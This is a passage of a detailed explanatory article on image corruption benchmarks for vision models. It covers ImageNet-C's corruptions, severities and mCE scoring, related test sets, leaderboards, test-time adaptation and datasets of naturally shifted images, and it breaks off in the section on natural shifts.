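# Image corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C and custom perturbation pipelines

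## What corruption tests measure, and why researchers wanted a standard one

An image corruption benchmark measures how well a computer vision model performs on degraded images, such as noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed ones. Researchers usually take clean photographs with known labels, degrade them with a program, and count how often the model still returns the right label. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Many teams instead write a custom pipeline, choosing their own image transformations, corruption strengths and scoring.

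Most of these tests began with image classifiers, which take a photograph and return one label from a fixed list, such as "teapot" or "golden retriever". Modern classifiers are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that are tuned on a large collection of labelled images called the training set. A network can score well on its training images by memorising them, so researchers judge it on a test set of labelled images kept out of training. The share of test images that the network labels correctly is its accuracy, or its clean accuracy when the images are unaltered.

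The standard collection is ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they built the version that most vision research uses. They queried image search engines in several languages for pictures of 1,000 categories, then paid online workers to confirm that each picture matched its category. This version has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so corruption tests usually start from the validation images. A hand check of 1,500 test images found only five wrong labels.

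### What clean accuracy leaves out

ImageNet's photographs are good, too. Many come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where people tend to upload the best of several shots, as Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) point out in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*. The test images come from the same pool as the training images, so high accuracy on them predicts accuracy on more photographs of that quality. It predicts accuracy much less reliably for images from a robot's camera, where nobody throws away the bad frames.

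The gap can be very large. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tested three classifiers that route each prediction through a layer of concepts a person can read. All three label at least 70% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, they get 9% or less. (The three share an image encoder, CLIP, that dates from 2021, so this is not evidence about the newest models.)

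Among the networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich compared, those that were more accurate on clean images mostly also made fewer errors on corrupted ones. But ResNet-18, which mislabels 30.2% of clean images, has a better corruption score than the older VGG-19, which mislabels only 27.6% (84.7 against 88.9, where lower is better). Researchers also can't tell from clean accuracy alone how much a model's accuracy will drop on corrupted images.

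### Corruptions, perturbations, natural shifts and adversarial examples

A corruption is a change to an image's appearance, such as noise or blur, that leaves the correct answer the same and isn't designed to fool a particular model. A synthetic corruption is one that an algorithm applies to a clean image. Hendrycks and Dietterich use "perturbation" for a much slighter change, such as shifting the image one pixel to the left. Perturbation tests measure whether the model's answer stays the same, right or wrong.

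Natural shifts are differences between training and test images that come from how people took or collected the pictures, such as different rooms, lighting, or upload years, rather than from an algorithm. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has deliberately altered, usually by an amount too small for a person to notice, so that a given classifier gets it wrong.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average:

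$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $f$ is the classifier. The function $c$ is one corruption, such as adding fog, so $c(x)$ is the foggy image and $f(c(x))=y$ means the classifier still labels it correctly. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that images and labels come from (in practice, the test set), and $\mathbb{P}$ is the probability of a correct label over that distribution. $C$ is the set of corruptions, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over them, weighting each by roughly how often it occurs in the world.

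Suppose a classifier labels 80% of foggy images correctly, 70% of blurred ones and 30% of noisy ones. With equal weights, its corruption robustness is 60%. If half the corrupted images it will be used on are foggy and the rest are split evenly between blur and noise, the figure is 65%. Counting every corruption equally in a benchmark therefore assumes that they are equally common in use.

For adversarial robustness they give a common formulation, which replaces the average with a minimum:

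$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The symbol $\delta$ stands for a set of small amounts added to the pixel values. $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of that addition, and $p$ selects the way of measuring size: with $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single value, and with $p=2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance. The budget $b$ caps the size. The minimum picks out whichever permitted $\delta$ hurts the classifier most. (Read literally, the formula applies one $\delta$ to every image. Real attacks usually search for a new one each time.)

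Corruptions do not depend on the classifier $f$, so one set of corrupted images can test every model, whereas an attacker has to search for new adversarial examples for each classifier. A model can also gain one kind of robustness without the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried a defence against adversarial examples that other researchers had already broken, and found that it still reduced by 41% the rate at which a network's predictions changed under ordinary small perturbations.

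### The five parts of a corruption test

To calculate the average, researchers have to choose five things: the source images, the transformations, the severity levels (numbered strength settings, usually from 1 for mild to 5 for strong), the score, and a rule on training data. The training rule is easy to overlook, but if a team trains its network on foggy pictures, a good result in fog doesn't show how the network will handle something new.

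A shared benchmark holds all five constant. ImageNet-C comes with ImageNet's validation images, 15 corruption types at five severities, a summary score, and a request not to train on those corruptions. When two teams follow the protocol, only their models differ. The training rule has changed, however. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), the first version of the paper, ruled out training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich have since withdrawn that version in favour of the 2019 one, in which they discourage such training and ask researchers to disclose it.

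In a custom pipeline, researchers make all of these five choices themselves. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used ImageNet plus 5,794 photographs of birds. They took four corruptions from ImageNet-C and wrote six more to imitate sensor faults. They calibrated five severities with image-similarity metrics, which measure how far a degraded image departs from its clean original, and set the top level so that accuracy would drop clearly but stay above chance. Besides accuracy, they scored how often the model's leading concept changed. They trained the tested models only on clean images.

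MMD-Bench, the test set in *CLEAR* (2026), is for models that handle images and text together, and it shares almost none of ImageNet-C's design choices. It has 16 corruptions at three strengths, and each image gets one corruption drawn at random. Both designs are reasonable, but a result at severity 5 on ImageNet-C can't be converted into a result at "Hard" on MMD-Bench.

### The tailor-made studies of 2016 to 2018

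Nearly all the evidence before ImageNet-C came from studies like Dodge and Karam's *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with five kinds of degradation. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. At a noise standard deviation of 90 on a 0–255 pixel scale, average accuracy fell below 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily. Lowering the contrast reduced accuracy much less, and JPEG compression hardly affected it until the quality setting dropped below 10 out of 100.

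Vasiljevic and colleagues studied only blur, but in more depth. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked. Strong defocus blur reduced the accuracy of the network VGG-16 from 90.88% to 60.97%. They then fine-tuned the network, or trained it briefly further, on a mix of sharp and defocused images. Its accuracy on blurred images rose to 87.01%, while its accuracy on sharp images fell by less than a third of a percentage point. The blurred images therefore still contained the information needed to classify them, and the network had done poorly because it lacked training on blur.

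Fine-tuning on one type of blur sometimes improved accuracy on another. Fine-tuning on camera shake raised accuracy from 61% to 82% under strong defocus and from 83% to 89% under horizontal motion blur. Fine-tuning on defocus raised accuracy under camera shake from 69% to 81% but slightly lowered it under motion blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich later summarised the study as showing that one type of blur is not enough to generalise to others, which is a harsher conclusion than these results support.

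Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested a commercial Google service that returns labels for any uploaded picture. They added impulse noise, which turns random pixel values fully dark or fully bright, and raised the amount in steps of five percentage points until the service returned completely different labels. On 100 ImageNet photographs, this took 14.25% noise on average. Filtering out the noise first mostly restored the original labels. The researchers call their method an attack. It falls between the two formulas above because the noise is random, but they increased it until this particular system failed.

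Other studies compared networks with people. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 online participants to tell ten dog breeds apart. People and networks did about equally well on clean photographs, but people did far better under noise and blur, even against networks fine-tuned on those same distortions.

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, showed pictures from 16 everyday categories for a fifth of a second each. Mild noise cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89.91% to 44.02%, but human accuracy fell only from 80.50% to 75.13%. There were just five observers, but a gap that large hardly depends on the sample. A larger follow-up by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, covered twelve manipulations in 82,880 trials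 and found people more robust than the networks to all but the minor colour changes.

The follow-up also trained networks from scratch on distorted images. Each network outscored people on the distortion it was trained on but did badly on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored near chance on uniform noise, although the two look much the same to a person. Even networks trained on every distortion except one of these two got only 11 to 14% on the one left out. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained specifically on that noise gets over 70%.

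All six studies agree that networks are fragile. Beyond that it is hard to put their results side by side, as their set-ups show:

| Study | Source images | Corruptions and strengths | Score | Trained on the test corruptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam, 2016 | 10,000 photographs, 1,000 classes | Five types, each on its own scale | Top-1 and top-5 accuracy | No |
| Vasiljevic and colleagues, 2016 | ImageNet validation photographs, resized | Blur only, several kinds | Mainly top-5 accuracy | With and without |
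| Hosseini and colleagues, 2017 | 100 ImageNet photographs, plus faces and text | Mainly impulse noise, in steps of five points | Noise needed to change the output | Unknown |
| Dodge and Karam, 2017 | 200 photographs, ten dog breeds | Noise and blur, five strengths each | Accuracy, no time limit for people | With and without |
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2017 | 16 everyday categories | Four types, 2 to 24 conditions | Accuracy, 0.2-second view for people | No |
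| Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | 16 everyday categories | Twelve types, mostly eight levels | Accuracy, 0.2-second view for people | With and without |

Two of the studies disagree about whether networks trained on a distortion can match people. Dodge and Karam found in 2017 that such networks still fell well short of people, while Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that they did better than people. The studies differed in too many ways to tell why. Training from scratch, as Geirhos and colleagues did, may work better than fine-tuning. The amount of data may also matter, since Dodge and Karam set aside only 25 training images per dog breed and Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues also showed people each image for only a fifth of a second, which may be too short for people to do their best.

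Smaller choices, such as input size, also affect results. Vasiljevic and colleagues ran VGG-16 on the same defocused images at two input sizes and got 61% at one and 23% at the other. Another team reporting a result for "VGG-16 under defocus blur" could have gotten either figure.

A team that picks its own corruptions can also deliberately choose ones its method handles well. Hendrycks and Dietterich said they hoped a general dataset would prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking".

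### Four views on what to test with

Not everyone accepts that a standard corruption set is the answer, and four views now compete.

- **One shared corruption set.** Everyone should run the same test, because only then can a difference in scores be put down to the models.
- **Naturally changed images.** Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 models and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carries over little or not at all to natural shifts, so the test images should be unaltered photographs from new sources.
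- **New corruptions.** Researchers should keep replacing the test corruptions, because a model whose training included similar images can score well without being able to handle anything unfamiliar.
- **A pipeline for one use.** A team should test for the faults its own cameras and networks produce, which a general list may leave out.

Researchers disagree about whether new transformations differ in kind from existing ones or mostly overlap with them. They also disagree about what a severity level means. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) shows that two programs both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, but their levels do not match. It is also unsettled whether tests made for classifiers carry over to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. A new pipeline also requires money and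 a way to compare its results with those from other pipelines.

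## The case for one shared test set: ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich argued that ImageNet-C would prevent cherry-picking, but they also made the bolder claim that a better score on it "should indicate general robustness gains, as the corruptions are diverse and numerous". Much of the later criticism is about whether 15 corruptions can stand in for all the others, which is an empirical question.

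Some of Hendrycks and Dietterich's best evidence for a broad test comes from a failed experiment. They ran a denoising filter over each image before ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, labelled it. The filter helped against noise, so a team that tested only noise would have reported a success. But it also seems to have smoothed away fine detail in images with other faults, and the network's overall score worsened from 76.7 to 82.1 (lower is better).

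### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

ImageNet-C groups its 15 test corruptions into four families. Each family has one extra corruption for validation, so researchers can tune a method without using the test corruptions.

| Family | Test corruptions | What they imitate | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors | Speckle noise, stronger on brighter pixels |
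| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a frosted window, a camera moving fast or towards the object | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight | Spatter, like rain or mud on the lens |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting conditions, stretched patches, enlarged low-resolution pictures, lossy files | Saturation, more or less colourful |

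The corruption families are loosely defined. Brightness counts as weather because daylight varies, and elastic distortion counts as digital although it doesn't match any obvious camera fault.

ImageNet-C applies 75 combinations of corruption and severity to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, producing 3.75 million images. Real corruptions vary even at the same severity, so the program adds random variation where possible. For example, it generates a different fog pattern for each image.

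### How the code makes noise, blur and fog

YAMLE, a machine learning library, includes a version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's released code that handles several image sizes. These are its settings for three of the corruptions on ImageNet-sized images:

| Severity | Gaussian noise: standard deviation (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Defocus blur: disc radius in pixels | Fog: thickness | Fog: smoothness |
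|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 10 | 3 | 1.4 |

To add Gaussian noise, the program rescales every pixel's red, green and blue values to lie between 0 and 1. It adds a separate random amount to each value, drawn from a bell curve with the listed standard deviation, and clips the results to that range. The strongest setting, 0.38, is about 97 on the usual 0–255 scale. That is slightly more noise than the level at which the four networks Dodge and Karam tested averaged under 20% accuracy.

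**Defocus blur** replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels in a disc around it. This imitates an out-of-focus lens, which spreads a point of light into a disc. A disc of radius 3 covers 29 pixels and a disc of radius 10 covers 317. A second parameter slightly softens the edge of the disc.

**Fog.** The program first draws a random cloud map $h$, with values from 0 to 1. It starts from a coarse grid of points and repeatedly fills in the points between them, adding smaller random amounts at each finer scale. The smoothness setting controls how fast those amounts shrink, so a lower value makes patchier fog. The program then combines the map with the image $x$:

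$$x' = (x + t\,h)\cdot\frac{m}{m+t}$$

Here $t$ is the thickness and $m$ is the brightest value in the original image. The fraction scales the result back down so that it isn't all white. If $m=1$, the original picture keeps $1/(1+1.5)$, or 40%, of its contrast at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. Severities 3 and 4 have equally thick fog and differ only in the fog's texture. The formula ignores distance, whereas real fog hides a distant car more than a near one.

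These settings don't ensure that level 3 of one corruption is as hard as level 3 of another. AlexNet, the 2012 network that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose as their baseline, misclassifies 56.5% of images under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise, averaged over the five levels. Their scoring method is meant to correct for these differences in difficulty.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

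Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error, or CE, adds up the five severities and divides by AlexNet's total for the same corruption:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 CEs. Researchers usually write it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Lower scores are better.

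A model can have a low mCE just because it is accurate in general. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative CE, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds to the clean error rate:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions.

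For Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error over the five severities is 88.6% and ResNet-50's is about 70.9%, so ResNet-50's CE is 70.9 / 88.6, or 80%. On clean images, AlexNet's error is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%. Noise therefore adds 45.1 points of error for AlexNet and 47.0 for ResNet-50, so ResNet-50's relative CE is 47.0 / 45.1, or 104%. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but noise raises its error rate by slightly more.

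The same pattern holds across the whole benchmark. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE falls from 100 to 76.7 while relative mCE rises from 100 to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness had barely changed and that nearly all the improvement came from better general accuracy.

That conclusion depends a lot on how one measures robustness. In their figures, averaged without weighting, AlexNet labels 56.5% of clean images and about 21% of corrupted ones correctly, while ResNet-50 drops from 76.1% to about 39%. The two models lose nearly the same number of points (35 and 37), but ResNet-50 keeps 51% of its clean accuracy, compared with 37% for AlexNet. ResNet-50 also labels nearly twice as many corrupted images correctly, which matters more to someone who only needs correct labels on bad images.

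Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives easy corruptions more weight. An extra percentage point of error adds 1.8 points to the CE for brightness but only 1.1 to the CE for impulse noise. The effect is stronger in relative mCE, because AlexNet loses only 17 points to JPEG compression and 49 to impulse noise. ResNet-50 loses about 23 points to JPEG, which gives it a relative CE of 132 for that corruption and helps push its relative mCE above 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would work in the CE formula, even one that is always wrong, which would turn mCE into a plain average error. Many later researchers have preferred that average.

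### ImageNet-P and the flip probability

The companion test, ImageNet-P, measures how steady a classifier's answers are. Each validation image becomes a short sequence of more than 30 frames in which the picture changes very slightly from frame to frame. There are ten kinds of change: Gaussian and shot noise, motion and zoom blur, snow, brightness, sliding, rotation, tilt and scale. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames between which the top answer changes:

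$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{D^f_p}{m(n-1)}$$

Here $D^f_p$ is the number of neighbouring pairs on which classifier $f$ changes its top answer under perturbation $p$. There are $m(n-1)$ neighbouring pairs in $m$ sequences of $n$ frames. For the two kinds of noise, where frames don't build on each other, each later frame is compared with the clean first frame instead.

In the scale sequences, an object grows or shrinks slightly from frame to frame. The prediction of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changes between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time, or nearly five times over 30 steps. AlexNet's changes 23.5% of the time. Dividing ResNet-18's figure by AlexNet's gives a flip rate of 66%, and the average of the ten flip rates is the mean flip rate, or mFR. A similar score measures how much the ranking of the top five labels changes.

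Models that are more accurate under corruption aren't always steadier. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better mFR (66.9 against 72.8). ImageNet-P has drawn much less interest than ImageNet-C. The project's page, last updated in August 2022 and reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, lists nine methods for ImageNet-C and only two for ImageNet-P.

### What researchers may train on

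Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how models handle corruptions that are new to them. They point out that people manage this easily, since a new Instagram filter doesn't stop anyone from recognising a friend. They therefore ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions. Researchers may still train on ImageNet and any other images they like, and may use ordinary augmentation (randomly altering training images so that the model learns to tolerate the change) and distortions outside the test set, such as uniform noise.

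Only researchers' honesty enforces that request, and it is hard to separate allowed corruptions from forbidden ones, since uniform noise looks a lot like Gaussian noise. A bigger difficulty came later with models trained on billions of web images. According to *LAION-C*, many of those images already have the faults that ImageNet-C imitates, so a model can see these faults in training without anyone breaking the rule.

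### From the 2019 results to today's scores

The original experiments included networks that did better than ResNet-50 on both mCE and relative mCE. DenseNet-121 makes slightly more errors on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%), but its mCE is 73.4 and its relative mCE is 92.8. The much larger ResNeXt-101 reached 62.2 and 80.1. The finding that robustness had "barely changed" therefore described the progression from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and the same paper reported exceptions to it. Shrinking a network made it less robust, and a heavily pruned one had an mCE of 84.6.

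Changing the training images also helped. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an mCE of 69.3 for a ResNet-50 whose training set included photographs repainted in the style of other pictures. Later teams reduced mCE much further, and the best ResNet-50 on the project's page, trained with the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix, has an mCE of 53.6. That is 23 points lower than the ordinary network's mCE, yet its clean error is slightly worse, at 24.2% compared with 23.85%. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C measures something clean accuracy misses.

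The strongest image encoders now score far better. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use. To test one, researchers freeze it and train a single final layer on clean ImageNet photographs. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several encoders this way:

| Encoder | Clean accuracy, % | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 |
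| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 40.0 |

DINOv3's score is between a quarter and a third of ResNet-50's, depending on whether it is read as mCE or plain error. The benchmark also still separates good models. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs, but its corruption error is 50% higher.

Older models still in use do much worse. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% for CLIP on ImageNet-C, ranging from 13.0% under Gaussian noise to 55.0% under brightness changes.

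Such figures are hard to compare across papers, even though the test is standard. The largest DINOv2 model scores 28.2 in *DINOv2* (2023) and 24.1 in the comparison above. Much of the gap probably comes from image width, which was 224 pixels in the earlier test and 448 in the later one.

Teams also choose different parts of the benchmark, though *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still describes ImageNet-C as standard. *SwordBench* (2026) draws on all 19 corruptions but drops severity 5, because corruption that strong often hides the object. *Later Is Better* (2026) reports only severity 5, using 5,000 images, on two newer corruption sets built to the same plan as ImageNet-C. Each choice is defensible, but many teams don't keep the scoring fixed, and without that a fixed set of images doesn't prevent cherry-picking.

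### Descendants: small images, digits and object detection

Hendrycks and Dietterich also released smaller versions of the benchmark. Tiny ImageNet-C has 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide. CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruption types and five severity levels to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32-pixel images, and it has become a standard test because it is quick to run. The corruptions are milder on images that small. In YAMLE's version of the code, the strongest Gaussian noise for 32-pixel images has a standard deviation of 0.10, which would fall between severities 1 and 2 on ImageNet-C.

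MNIST-C applies the idea to handwritten digits. It drew 31 candidate corruptions from earlier research, including superimposed zigzags, and set each to a strength that made models perform worse but left the digit readable. It adapted several, such as fog and glass blur, from ImageNet-C.

Object detection needed more adjustment because a detector has to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it, so one right-or-wrong answer per image isn't enough. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues rewrote the 15 corruptions to work on images of any size and applied them to three detection datasets. The results are Pascal-C and Coco-C, with everyday scenes, and Cityscapes-C, with street scenes. As in ImageNet-C, they reserved the four extra corruptions for validation and ruled out training on the test corruptions.

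Their main score starts from average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 100 of how well a detector finds objects and places its boxes. Mean performance under corruption, or mPC, averages it over all corruptions and severities:

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{\text{sum of all 75 values of }P_{c,s}}{75},\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

$P_{c,s}$ is the detector's performance under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ is its performance on unaltered images. The second score, rPC, is the share of clean performance that the detector keeps under corruption. Neither formula involves AlexNet, which makes both easier to read than mCE.

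A common detector, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 encoder, keeps 60% of its performance on Pascal-C, 50% on Coco-C and 33% on Cityscapes-C, where many objects are small. The same corruptions can therefore reduce performance much more on one set of source images than on another.

Michaelis and colleagues also found that improving a detector's encoder helped more on corrupted images than improving its later stages. On Coco-C, giving Faster R-CNN the strongest encoder they tried raised both clean performance (from 36.3 to 41.3) and corrupted performance (from 18.2 to 23.4) by about 5 points. Keeping the ResNet-50 encoder and improving the later stages instead raised clean performance almost as much, to 41.2, but corrupted performance only to 20.7. Their explanation is that better later stages can't recover information the encoder has already lost.

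They also report that detectors with better scores on the synthetic corruptions coped better with real rain, snow and darkness. This would strongly support the bolder claim behind ImageNet-C if it held generally, but Taori and colleagues' comparison of 204 classifiers gives reason to doubt that it does.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard mainly for adversarial robustness, where weak attacks had made many defences look better than they were. It also includes common corruptions, another kind of change that shouldn't alter a classifier's prediction. The corruption score is average accuracy over all corruption types and severities, and the team reruns the standard evaluation itself instead of relying on submitted figures.

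Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the project's page, lists a top score of 92.78% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 73.46% for a model with standard training. On ImageNet-C, the top entry, a DeiT-B network, scores 67.55%, compared with 39.48% for the standard ResNet-50 and 21.12% for AlexNet. That entry dates from April 2022, and the leaderboard doesn't include newer encoders such as DINOv3, so it is a poor guide to the current state of the art.

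The page also shows why testing one corruption isn't enough. Training networks to resist adversarial examples helps on average across all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but a test on fog alone would suggest that it's harmful. In the strongest fog, an ordinary network gets 74.4% of images right, while three networks trained this way get between 22.0% and 38.8%.

A leaderboard can make preprocessing mistakes even when it runs every model through the same code. Until May 2022, RobustBench resized and cropped ImageNet-C images that were already the right size. Fixing this changed the order of the top two models.

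### The objection that models could adapt

ImageNet-C's protocol assumes that a model handles each image independently. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argue in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that this is often unrealistic. A car that drives into a hailstorm stays in it for a while, and a hospital scanner produces the same kind of image all day. In such cases, a model can use the many unlabelled images it receives to adapt to the corruption, so the benchmark underestimates how well it could do.

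Schneider and colleagues' method uses batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that rescales intermediate values to the range later layers were trained on. It subtracts a mean and divides by a measure of spread, both of which normally come from the clean training images. Fog or noise shifts the intermediate values, so the stored mean and spread no longer match them. Schneider and colleagues recompute both from the corrupted images, which requires no labels or retraining.

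With only a few corrupted images, the new figures would be unreliable, so they blend them with the old ones:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the mean from training, $\mu_t$ is the mean from $n$ test images, and $N$ sets how much weight the training mean gets. They blend the variance the same way. With $N=16$, a single test image gets a weight of 1/17, and eight images together get 1/3. They chose $N$ using the four validation corruptions, which are meant for tuning.

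Adapting to one image lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. More images helped further, and other networks gained too:

| Model | mCE without adaptation | With 8 images | With thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |

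Schneider and colleagues found that most of the benefit arrives within 32 to 64 images. All 25 standard networks they tested improved, typically by around ten points. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported a similar effect in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, where ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%. Schneider and colleagues reached 48.6% from the same starting point with eight images. The two teams could check each other this closely only because they used the same test images, which is a fairly strong argument for a shared set.

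Schneider and colleagues also found limits to these gains. When each batch mixed different corruptions and severities, adaptation barely reduced the error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. It also did not help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The smaller of those stayed at about 51.6, and the largest got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Today's strongest encoders also train on huge datasets, so the original protocol may underestimate them much less than it did the networks of 2020.

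Another reason for caution is that each batch in these experiments contains different photographs that share one corruption. Thirty-two consecutive frames from a car's camera span about a second and show nearly the same scene, so their statistics could reflect that scene as much as the weather.

Adaptation has since become its own research field, with mixed results. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) examines each combination of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C separately and finds that adapting can raise accuracy in some and lower it in others. The method in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* raises CLIP's average ImageNet-C accuracy only from 25.7% to 26.3%. A rival method scores 9.6% under Gaussian noise, below plain CLIP's 13.0%.

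The usual tests for adaptation are also artificial. They present the 15 corruptions one after another, all at severity 5, without resetting the model in between. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the field, says this set-up makes results reproducible but warns against treating them as a proxy for adaptation in general. Real conditions include more than 15 types of corruption, several often occur at once, and the mix of objects in view can change along with the weather.

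Schneider and colleagues wanted to keep ImageNet-C but asked researchers to report scores both with and without adaptation, which requires no new images. The adapted score is more useful to a team whose camera will have the same fault for hours, provided the test batches resemble what the camera will record. If a fault appears without warning, or the images are a stream of unrelated uploads, the original one-image score is the better guide.

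## The case for images that changed naturally

With or without adaptation, an ImageNet-C score measures performance on photographs that a program has degraded. Supporters of natural test images point out that deployed models meet many other changes, such as a new camera, another country, an odd viewpoint, or a drawing instead of a photograph. Nobody can write most of these changes as a function applied to pixels. Taori and colleagues grant that synthetic corruptions are a good starting point, because they are precisely defined and work on any image. But classifiers ultimately have to cope with shifts that nobody designed, so on this view researchers should collect new test images instead of corrupting existing ones.

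### Six collections and the shifts they contain

| Dataset | How researchers built it | What differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Repeated ImageNet's own collection procedure to get 10,000 new photographs | Almost nothing a person would notice |
| ObjectNet | Asked workers to photograph household objects at home, with set rooms, angles and positions | Background, viewpoint and pose |
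| ImageNet-A | Kept 7,500 web photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified | Whatever that network finds hard |
| ImageNet-R | Gathered 30,000 paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions | Style and medium |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Gathered about 50,000 sketches through image search | No colour, little texture |
| WILDS | Split a range of existing datasets by where the data came from | New hospitals, new wildlife cameras and similar changes |

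Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) to check whether years of testing on the same images had inflated the scores. They followed the original procedure closely. They sampled the pictures about a decade later, but *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) notes that the photographs come from Flickr and from the same upload period as ImageNet's. Accuracy still dropped, while the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new pictures are slightly harder, not because the models had overfitted to the old ones. According to research that Taori and colleagues cite, people do about equally well on both sets, so a perfect classifier shouldn't lose much accuracy either.

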